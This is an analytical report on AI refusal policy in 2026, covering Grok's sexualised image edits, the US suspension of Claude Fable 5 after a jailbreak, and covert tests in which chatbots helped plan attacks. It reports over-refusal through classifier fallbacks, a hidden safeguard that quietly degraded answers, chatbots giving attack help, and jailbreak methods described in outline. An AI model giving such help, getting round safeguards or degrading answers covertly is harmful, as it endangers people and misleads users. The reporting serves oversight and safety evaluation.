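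The second restriction was also narrow. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. xAI left its rules looser on the separate Grok app and website, where it was not under the same pressure. Users could still make sexual content there in private, and those images were harder for journalists to find and mostly outside Ofcom's reach. The Online Safety Act, the British law Ofcom enforces, mainly covers content that users share with one another, search results and pornography. Ofcom (2026) therefore said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service.

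In July 2025 xAI had taken Grok's text replies offline within a day, without waiting for a regulator. Reversing a faulty update is easier than building a filter for images, but xAI could have switched off image editing just as quickly, as Google did with Gemini's pictures of people. xAI had a commercial reason to leave it on. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that a four-day surge had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, though he did not mention the images. According to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Musk at first laughed at the images and praised the growth in users. Publicity may do less to change a developer's policy when the failure attracts users. Two episodes at one company are thin evidence for this, but it would explain why xAI responded faster to the less harmful failure.

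### Counting the images

The best-known figures come from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The Center drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. It counted an image as sexualised if it was photorealistic and showed sexual fluids, a person in a sexual position or situation, or a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing.

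An AI tool flagged 12,995 of the 20,000 images (65%) as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million. The Center also used AI to find sexualised images of children, then checked by hand that the person in each was clearly under 18. It found 101, which scales up to about 23,000.

Sampling error hardly affects the larger estimate. For a share p in a random sample of n images, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

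1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.65 and n = 20,000, this gives a margin of 0.7 percentage points, or about 30,000 images, in either direction. The estimate for children, roughly 19,000 to 28,000, is much less precise because it is based on only 101 images.

The AI tool's mistakes could matter more. The Center reports an F1 score of 95%, which combines the share of flagged images that really were sexualised with the share of sexualised images that the tool flagged. A tool could get this score by catching every sexualised image but being wrong about nearly a tenth of those it flagged, and the true total would then be about 2.7 million. It could also get this score if it never wrongly flagged an image but missed nearly a tenth of the sexualised ones, and the true total would then be about 3.3 million. The score alone isn't enough to tell which total is closer to the truth.

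Other counts used different definitions. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. Bouchaud found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of 20,000 images, some from before the surge. The exact total is therefore uncertain, but sexualised images were clearly a large part of what people used the feature for.

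The Center did not see the users' requests or the original photographs, so it couldn't tell how many of the 3 million images showed real people who had not consented, or how many of the originals were already sexualised. Bouchaud found that people mostly called on Grok under other users' posts, which suggests that lack of consent was common, but that finding covers all kinds of requests, including ordinary questions.

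The definition matters most for the images of children. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. The Center's figure is a central estimate, not a minimum, and it includes pictures of children in swimwear, which may not all meet the legal definition. Robins-Early (2026) reports in *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos* that Musk denied knowing of "any naked underage images" from Grok. Even if true, his denial does not contradict the Center's count, because an image can sexualise a child without showing the child naked.

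A count of real outputs is much harder for a developer to dismiss than a failure that a tester elicits. When reporters got Meta's chatbots to engage in sexual roleplay, Meta could call the tests manufactured. xAI could not say this about millions of images that Grok had posted at users' request.

But the count doesn't show how often Grok refused. About 3 million sexualised images would appear on X if users made 3.1 million requests and Grok refused almost none, or if they made 6 million and Grok refused half. Testers know what they asked, so they can record every refusal, and they can also reach parts of a service that aren't public. Common Sense Media (2026), an American organisation that reviews media for families, used accounts representing 13- to 17-year-olds on Grok's app and website as well as on X. It found that Grok did not effectively identify teenagers, though such a test can't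 show how many real teenagers saw adult content. Ofcom combined the approaches. It opened its case because of images that real users made, and in February it announced an audit of Grok on X using its own accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

### xAI's defence

On 14 January, the day of the second restriction, Musk wrote that, with adult content switched on, Grok should allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans (not real ones)", as in R-rated films. He called this the de facto standard in America and said the rules would vary with the law elsewhere. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reproduces the post.

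Musk's argument is a reasonable case for allowing images of invented adults, but it does not cover the images that caused the outcry, which were edited photographs of real people. A picture of an invented adult humiliates nobody, and Altman made a similar argument for letting adults use ChatGPT as they wish. Gemini's refusals, which helped to prompt Trump's order against "woke AI", had also shown that excessive caution can do harm. But the distinction between real and invented people is especially important for an editing tool, because it usually starts from a photograph of a real person.

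xAI's other defence puts the responsibility on users. In early January X said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. In July xAI sued a man for using Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. In November X said that people who tried to make sexual images of minors had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that it had acted promptly to tighten them.

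Punishing users may deter some of them, but does little for the person in the picture once the image is public. Holyrood reported that 29 of the 101 images of children that the Center had found were still publicly accessible on 15 January. xAI also reports suspected abuse material to America's National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but Harrison Dupré writes that the organisation has said more than 90% of xAI's reports are useless because they leave out key information.

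The claim about circumvention does not fit the events of January well, when Grok complied with plainly worded requests, but it may fit the following months better. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June, instructions for getting round the January restrictions were circulating publicly and *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) on Grok's website. In September, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok was still generating banned content, according to Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026).

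### The legal cases

The official inquiries have moved far more slowly than the restrictions. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator narrowed its case to illegal content in October to finish sooner, and had not yet made any findings. It dropped the part about children's access to pornography, at least for now, after X fixed a fault in its age checks. The fault had little to do with Grok, but the fix is the clearest case here of a company correcting a specific problem that a regulator had raised.

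The European Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its network, as the Digital Services Act requires of very large platforms. It had reached no decision by early December. Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports under the act, and that in one of them it had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. The EU's new ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect the same week, but Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs new rules more than it needs to enforce existing ones.

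In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, on 23 November. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes these as the first state lawsuits against SpaceX. Both states rely on consumer protection law and allege that the companies misled people about Grok's safeguards. The maximum penalty for each wilful violation is $2,500 in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon, so the total would depend heavily on how the courts count violations.

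People shown in the images have also sued. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, alleges that Grok posted sexualised pictures of her, including some that removed her hijab. She also alleges that when she reported them, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else, according to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). She has yet to prove this in court. Before going public, SpaceX estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million, Clubic reported.

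Oregon's case could affect refusals most directly. The state argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice, and it wants a permanent court order as well as money. xAI adopted all of its January restrictions voluntarily and could loosen them again, but a court order could prevent that.

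## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 after a reported jailbreak

The official inquiries into Grok have run for most of 2026, but the US government acted much faster against Claude Fable 5, a new model from Anthropic. In June, it restricted the model a day after a cabinet member heard about a jailbreak that had caused no known harm. Anthropic responded by taking the model offline for everyone.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 alongside Claude Mythos 5. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. It had limited an earlier Mythos model to Glasswing members since April because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said it would release such a model to everyone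 only once it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

Fable 5's main safeguard was a set of classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user got a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback. It is less restrictive than a refusal, but the user still loses whatever Fable 5 could have added, so a fallback on a harmless request is a mild form of over-refusal.

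### A wide safety margin

A classifier estimates how likely a request is to be harmful, and the developer sets the threshold at which the system blocks it. A lower threshold gives a wider safety margin, so the classifier misses fewer harmful requests but blocks more harmless ones. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

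An invented example shows what a wider margin costs. Suppose users send 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests blocked | 90% | 99% |
| Harmful requests blocked | 900 | 990 |
| Share of harmless requests blocked | 1% | 5% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,990 | 49,950 |

The wide margin blocks 90 more harmful requests and 39,960 more harmless ones, or 444 harmless requests for each extra harmful one. Harmful requests are so rare that about 98% of the requests it blocks are harmless.

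Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what the 90 requests would have led to. If one of them would have helped someone shut down a power grid, it is worth having a slightly weaker model give 39,960 answers. But if the senders could have got the same help from another chatbot, the wider margin achieves almost nothing.

Anthropic released Fable 5 with imprecise classifiers because building more precise ones would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It estimated that the safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the rate could vary widely between users. Someone planning a holiday might never see a fallback, whereas a biologist would see them constantly because Anthropic had chosen to block nearly all questions about biology.

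### The first complaints

Users objected within days. Silicon Canals reported that Fable 5 could not explain what a prion is (a misfolded protein that causes brain disease) without falling back to the weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic said it was working on the false positives in biology.

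*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards also prevented several independent organisations from fully evaluating Fable 5, because the model refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some evaluators withheld their private test questions because Anthropic now kept all prompts and answers for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks.

The sharpest criticism concerned a hidden safeguard. Silicon Canals found a disclosure in Fable 5's system card, the technical report released with the model, that Fable 5 restricted its help without telling users when it detected work on developing frontier language models. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi says this affected about 0.03% of traffic and reports that Anthropic reversed course within 48 hours. After that, users could see when the restriction applied.

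The small percentage makes the problem look smaller than it is. If a model may secretly give worse answers to some people, anyone who gets a poor answer, including a researcher testing the model, has reason to wonder whether the model failed or a safeguard interfered. A visible fallback may be more annoying, but the user at least knows to rephrase the question or go elsewhere.

### Amazon's report and the government's order

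Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards and led it to identify security flaws in software. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). On Thursday 11 June, two days after the launch, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Fortune's account comes from two unnamed people familiar with Amazon.

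Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, then called a meeting of senior officials, The Decoder reported. On Friday the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source at Anthropic as saying that the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller cited a "national security threat" but gave no details, and Anthropic left the models up.

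At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, placing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. The controls covered everyone outside the United States and all foreign nationals inside it, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off every user. The programmer Willison (2026) was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and the replies stopped at 9:59 pm.

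According to HEAL Security, the letter relied on a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" and on a rule about goods that might reach foreign military intelligence. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier use of export controls of this kind. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out.

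### Whether the jailbreak was dangerous

The government's case is known mainly from brief remarks to the press. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that this had raised fears about national security. David Sacks, formerly the administration's adviser on AI, wrote that a "highly credible" partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak. According to Fortune's (2026) summary of his post, Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it reluctantly imposed the controls when he refused.

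Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports the most serious allegation, that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Mythos. If that is right, the safeguards separating the public model from the restricted one had failed almost completely.

Amazon did not confirm this. Its spokesperson said that it was "not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that the company did not share details of such discussions. The statement suggests that the government approached Amazon, but Fortune's sources say that Jassy raised the matter. It also does not indicate how dangerous Amazon thought the finding was.

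Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening. The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It had also seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor flaws that were already known. After more than two weeks of further work, it reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws described in Amazon's report.

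If an attacker could have found the same flaws with Opus 4.8, then getting past Fable 5's safeguards produced no capability gain. The result for Kimi K2.7 especially weakens the case for an export control, because an order meant to keep a capability from foreign intelligence services does little good if a Chinese company already offers it.

Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and has held two government advisory roles, reached a similar conclusion after reading Amazon's report. She said the report described a technique defenders use, not a jailbreak, and The Decoder quotes her calling the government's response wildly disproportionate. However, she reviewed the report at Anthropic's request (Fortune, 2026), and Anthropic ran the tests on other models itself.

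Anthropic's first statement mentioned only the discovery of flaws, but on 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. The code probably gave an attacker no advantage, but it makes the failure of the safeguards look worse, because a list that Anthropic published after the relaunch includes developing exploits among the activities that Fable 5 should block. The list classes finding flaws that other models can already find as a low-risk activity, which the classifiers block only as part of the safety margin.

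Anthropic argued that the bypass had only entered this margin. It distinguishes such minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones. A universal jailbreak would have justified considerable alarm, since it would have given ordinary users something close to Mythos 5.

Testing before launch had found no universal jailbreak. Outside researchers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one in a bug bounty, a scheme that rewards people for reporting flaws. Fable 5 also complied with none of another tester's direct requests for help with cyberattacks, whether made plainly or with 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But Anthropic disclosed at launch that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test. Its statement on 12 June did not mention this.

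The comparison with weaker models has a larger gap, because it covers only the flaws that Amazon's researchers asked about, which were apparently easy to find. The same technique might also get the model to find difficult flaws that weaker models can't. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to test the technique on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find and report how often it worked. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, which contradicts the claim reported by Fox Business, but its published comparison doesn't show which claim is right.

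Anthropic argued more broadly that every model on the market is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so a precedent of recalling models over them would halt almost all new releases. The premise is sound, since Cisco's attacks succeeded at least some of the time on each of the 15 models it tested in 2026. But Anthropic had said that Mythos was too dangerous to release without safeguards, which was never thought true of most of those models. A bypass found within two days is therefore more worrying in Fable 5 than in an ordinary chatbot, and the government could reasonably want to know how far it went.

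The way the government went about finding out is harder to defend. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no specific details of the threat, so the company could not respond to them. Anthropic knew about Amazon's finding by then, but it may not have known what the government had concluded from it. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time. Sacks denied any connection, while The Decoder, citing a source who spoke to Axios, suggested that the White House had wanted to send a message.

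### The return on 1 July

The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Lutnick said his department had evaluated the risk of diversion "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July.

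During the suspension, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company said that the classifier blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and that the answers that still got through might not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Both claims come only from Anthropic. The company also said that CAISI, the government's testing centre, had tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the old safeguards, which other officials had considered grounds for a recall.

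The 99% figure applies to one technique and is weak evidence about variations on it. Even that technique might eventually get through if someone kept trying, but Anthropic's monitoring is supposed to catch people who make many attempts, which is one reason the company kept records for 30 days.

The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. By its own account, Anthropic made Fable 5 worse for ordinary programmers to stop a behaviour it considered routine and defensive. There is some value in fixing a known weakness before anyone learns to exploit it further. Still, Anthropic had already said publicly that the behaviour posed no particular danger, so this is unusually clear evidence of a developer tightening its refusals because of outside pressure.

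*Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It* (Harvey, 2026) reported that developers had mixed feelings about the model's return. Some were convinced that Anthropic had made the model less intelligent. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), an outside testing group found within a day that the model itself had not changed. The classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

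Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most powerful models and their safeguards, prompt reports of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It started a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5, and said it would monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. These arrangements might have prevented the confusion of 12 June, when the cabinet learned of a finding during a phone call about something else.

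### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. In July it published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which scores a jailbreak on four axes and uses the total to determine its level.

| Axis | Question | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | The output speeds up the work of experts |
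| Breadth | How many kinds of target or task does it work on? | One technique works on many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work is needed to turn it into an attack? | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain it? | It is already public |

The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of the other axes. Assessors can raise the final level when the total seems to underestimate the danger, but they can't lower it.

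Anthropic rates jailbreaks separately on capability gain, which concerns an attacker's skill in hacking, and ease of weaponisation, which concerns skill in prompting. Output that speeds up an expert scores higher on capability gain than output that helps only beginners, or mostly wrong answers that only an expert could sort through. A jailbreak that takes many retries and a lot of careful wording scores low on ease of weaponisation, even if the result is impressive.

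Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in very widely used software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw just before then, when no other tool could, the gain would have been large, because an attacker would have learned of a way into a huge number of systems. If a model finds the same flaw today, the gain is zero, because every security scanner already detects it.

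This is a sensible way to measure what an attacker gains, and it would have focused the argument in June on the right question. Amazon's finding would rate CJS-0 by Anthropic's account of the evidence, in which there was no capability gain. It might have rated CJS-3 or CJS-4 by the account in Fox Business, in which it opened up abilities that no other public model had. Both sides could have used the scale to see precisely what they disagreed about, but they would still have needed tests of what the jailbreak can do to determine who was right.

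Each new model also raises the baseline of what is "widely available", so the same output from the next model counts as a smaller gain. If one company's model helps attackers a little more than its rivals' models do, and the rivals then catch up, each company can truthfully say that its own jailbreaks add almost nothing to what is already available, even though attackers as a group have become much more capable. Comparing models only with one another misses this increase, so security officials would also need to track how the baseline is rising.

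Adding the scores is another weakness. A secret jailbreak that gave experts major help with one catastrophic flaw would get the top score of 4 for capability gain, but 0 for breadth and 0 for discoverability. A well-known trick that gave modest help with many kinds of attack could get a higher total. Anthropic anticipates this by letting assessors raise the level for a single severe output even when the technique is narrow. But the most dangerous cases then depend on the assessor's judgement, which the scale was supposed to make less necessary.

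A jailbreak scores 0 for discoverability while a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, and gets the full score once it is public. Publishing a jailbreak therefore makes it more severe, even though publication may also lead to a fix. Anthropic outlined Amazon's technique in its own statement on 12 June, which it probably would not have done if it had privately believed the technique was dangerous. The disclosure is therefore modest evidence that Anthropic meant what it said.

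Anthropic drafted the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and invited other developers to join. Helping to draft the scale doesn't commit a company to using it, though Amazon's involvement is notable after what happened in June. Anthropic seems to have started using the scale by September, when it wrote in the Fable 5.1 system card that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". The draft covers only cybersecurity, so it can't be used to rate a jailbreak in biology, where Anthropic's blocking was broadest.

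### Biology and the gradual loosening

Anthropic had reasons to make Fable 5 more cautious about biology than its earlier models. Before the launch, it tested whether its models could predict how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Although Anthropic had not trained its Mythos-class models for this task, they did better than models built for work on proteins. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic concluded from its assessments that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities they could not find anywhere else. No one has substantiated a claim nearly as strong about Amazon's jailbreak.

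Helpful biology requests are hard to tell from harmful ones. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the organism the vaccine protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives both examples and adds that a sophisticated attacker would make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Anthropic therefore blocked almost all biology requests at first and planned to allow more as its classifiers improved.

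On 7 August, Anthropic released the first large improvement to its biology classifier. Staff had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should allow and block, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. People asking about lab results or symptoms and students asking about biology were interrupted far less often, and healthcare workers could get more help with clinical tasks.

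Professional researchers gained much less. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, by then the newer Opus 5. Anthropic admitted that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Blocking a vaccine researcher is not a false positive in Anthropic's terms, because the company intends to block that kind of work whoever is doing it. A more accurate classifier therefore wouldn't help this researcher, who would need Anthropic to change the rule or grant special access.

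| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect reported by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July | New cybersecurity classifier | Over 99% of Amazon's technique blocked, more false positives |
| 7 August | Retrained biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 |

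Anthropic acknowledged in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) that the September changes responded to customer complaints. Joseph Perla, whose company directs customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). The 60% figure comes from ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*. Axios also listed the 85% reduction in biology among the September changes, but this was most likely the August improvement.

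Fable 5.1 was better at hacking than Fable 5, so Anthropic gave it a wider safety margin. A developer can widen the margin and still reduce false positives if the classifier gets better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. In the invented example, a classifier that caught 99% of harmful requests while blocking only 2% of harmless ones would block 19,980 harmless requests with no loss of safety, 60% fewer than the 49,950 blocked under the wide margin.

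The safeguards still interfered with harmless work, however. Anthropic published scores for both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which measures how well a model carries out tasks through a computer's command line. According to paddo, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower, and Anthropic attributed the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards, even though the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, any difference between their scores must come from the safeguards or from chance, which makes this comparison better evidence of over-refusal than complaints are.

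Paddo also noticed in the system card that, in Anthropic's own tests of attacks on the system, every successful attack ran on the weaker fallback model. Falling back to a weaker model therefore seems to limit how much an attacker can get, but blocking a request does not always end the danger, because the fallback model may still comply.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 reduced the blocks again, with about 55% fewer requests blocked overall than under Fable 5.1 in early testing across three of Anthropic's products. If cybersecurity and biology accounted for nearly all the blocks, the separate reductions of 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology imply that about three-quarters of the blocks had been in cybersecurity. If biology fallbacks stayed at their August level until Fable 5.2, about nine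 remain for every 100 at launch.

Anthropic says the safeguards in Fable 5.2 are as robust as before. The fall in blocks is consistent with that claim, but also with a classifier that lets more harmful requests through. To find out which is true, someone would have to run the same harmful requests and jailbreaks against both versions and count how many each failed to block.

The model still blocks penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission, as well as exploit writing and most biology research. For this work, Anthropic now relies on checking who the user is. A vaccine laboratory and a would-be poisoner may send the same question, and a classifier that reads only the question cannot tell them apart. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes recently expanded verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life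 sciences, through which organisations can apply for Mythos. Business customers outside the cybersecurity programme can also use Mythos 5.2 through a separate Anthropic product that scans their code for flaws.

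## Covert tests of chatbots for help with violent attacks

Earlier messages in a conversation sometimes reveal a user's purpose when the question itself doesn't. Two investigations published in 2026 examined how chatbots treat people who seem to be planning violence. CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the campaign group that counted Grok's sexualised images, had testers hint at violent plans and then ask for information that would help carry them out. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), a watchdog that works for Congress, kept asking for help with an attack until they got past the refusals.

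| | CNN and the Center | GAO |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | November and December 2025 | Spring 2026 |
| Publication | 11 March 2026 | 18 November 2026 |
| Products | Ten chatbots | Four platforms |
| Scenarios | 18 | Two, with two platforms each |
| Testers' cover | Mostly 13-year-old boys | Ordinary people who knew little about AI |
| Unit judged | Each response | The whole attempt |
| Result | About 75% of responses gave help | All four attempts produced a usable plan |

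### Teenagers who hinted at violence

CNN and the Center tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The testers posed as boys in the United States and Ireland, according to *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'*, a news agency story republished by LexisNexis. However, Cueto writes in *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks* that the fake profiles "included" minors, so a few testers may have posed as adults.

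The scenarios included school shootings, religious bombings and assassinations. A tester first gave the chatbot clues, such as racist remarks, antisemitic ideas or the slang of incels (an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of relationships). The tester then asked about places to target and weapons to use, without needing a jailbreak. The researchers counted a response as assistance if it gave practical information about targets or weapons, and they also noted whether the chatbot discouraged or encouraged the attack.

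Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, and the other two, Claude and My AI, refused more than half the time. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that Perplexity helped in 100% of its responses and Meta AI in 97%. Claude also discouraged the tester in 76% of its responses and often suggested a crisis helpline. DeepSeek told one tester "Happy (and safe) shooting!", according to the Center's summary, which beSpacific reposted as *Killer Apps*. Character.AI was the only chatbot that encouraged violence, doing so in seven cases, according to passages from the study in Collecting My Thoughts' *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*.

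The difference between products is the most useful result, because all ten chatbots faced the same scenarios. A campaign group has an interest in choosing scenarios that make chatbots look bad, but Claude did fairly well on these, which makes it hard for the other companies to argue that refusing was technically impossible.

The exact percentages are less reliable. Newser's *Chatbots Thought They Were Teens, Encouraged Violence* (2026) mentions hundreds of tests, but a chatbot's responses within one scenario are probably similar, so each chatbot's score is based on something closer to 18 independent trials. If Perplexity helped in all 18 independent trials, its true refusal rate could still be as high as 15%, at 95% confidence.

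The scoring also treats very different answers alike. According to Newser, the help included politicians' office addresses, which are usually public. A chatbot fails if it gives a senator's office address to someone who has just hinted at wanting to hurt the senator, but refusing to give it to anyone would be over-refusing. Researchers could measure this by asking the same questions from accounts that had given no such hints. A chatbot that helped both groups equally often would be ignoring the hints, while one that refused both would be too cautious in general.

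These tests came before OpenAI's wide release of age estimation and Meta's suspension of chatbot characters for teenagers, both in January 2026, so they can't show how well either change works.

### GAO's four attempts

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the four most-used platforms as of April 2026: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO randomly assigned two to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid that would cause economic harm. Random assignment prevented the investigators from giving the scenario they thought was easier to a platform they expected to fail. GAO labelled the platforms A to D and did not disclose which was which.

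In *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, the consultant Brinsa (2026) describes the procedure in more detail. The investigators opened individual accounts under false identities. They first tried ready-made prompts from academic studies, the US standards agency NIST and the research organisation MITRE, but these failed on all four platforms. They then adapted their prompts to each platform's answers and used common techniques for getting past safeguards. They also paid for subscriptions to Claude, Gemini and Grok for higher usage limits. A test ended when the platform gave potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

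Each test took less than 12 hours. All four platforms named specific targets in a major US city, two suggested an exact date and time, and one suggested a season. Safeguards also responded in every test, for example by refusing a request or removing information. CBS News wrote in the headline of *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* that the platforms planned an attack "when asked to", which leaves out the refusals and the hours of work it took to get past them.

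GAO investigators then checked the plans by consulting a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies, visiting suggested locations and looking into whether the materials were available. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), GAO's Kevin Walsh said experts had confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect.

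The checks also found mistakes. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that one plan put roads in the wrong place and another overlooked high walls that would have made the targets hard to see. GAO built no device and could not verify every step. It used "viable" to mean that a person could probably carry out the plan, which is a lower standard than a successful attack.

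Both investigations included ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Claude had discouraged CNN's testers most of the time, yet a few months later GAO got a plan from it. Evidently, a chatbot can resist users who openly hint at violence and still help one who keeps trying and hides the purpose of the questions. ChatGPT and Gemini had helped CNN's testers more than half the time but refused GAO's ready-made opening prompts. OpenAI and Google may have tightened their safeguards after December, or GAO's prompts may have been easier to recognise as dangerous than a teenager's question about a place.

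Walsh told FedScoop that working out the motive behind a question "is currently beyond this technology". That overstates the limitation, since Claude often responded to the hints in CNN's tests. A chatbot can use any evidence of motive the user supplies, but it has much less evidence when the user lies.

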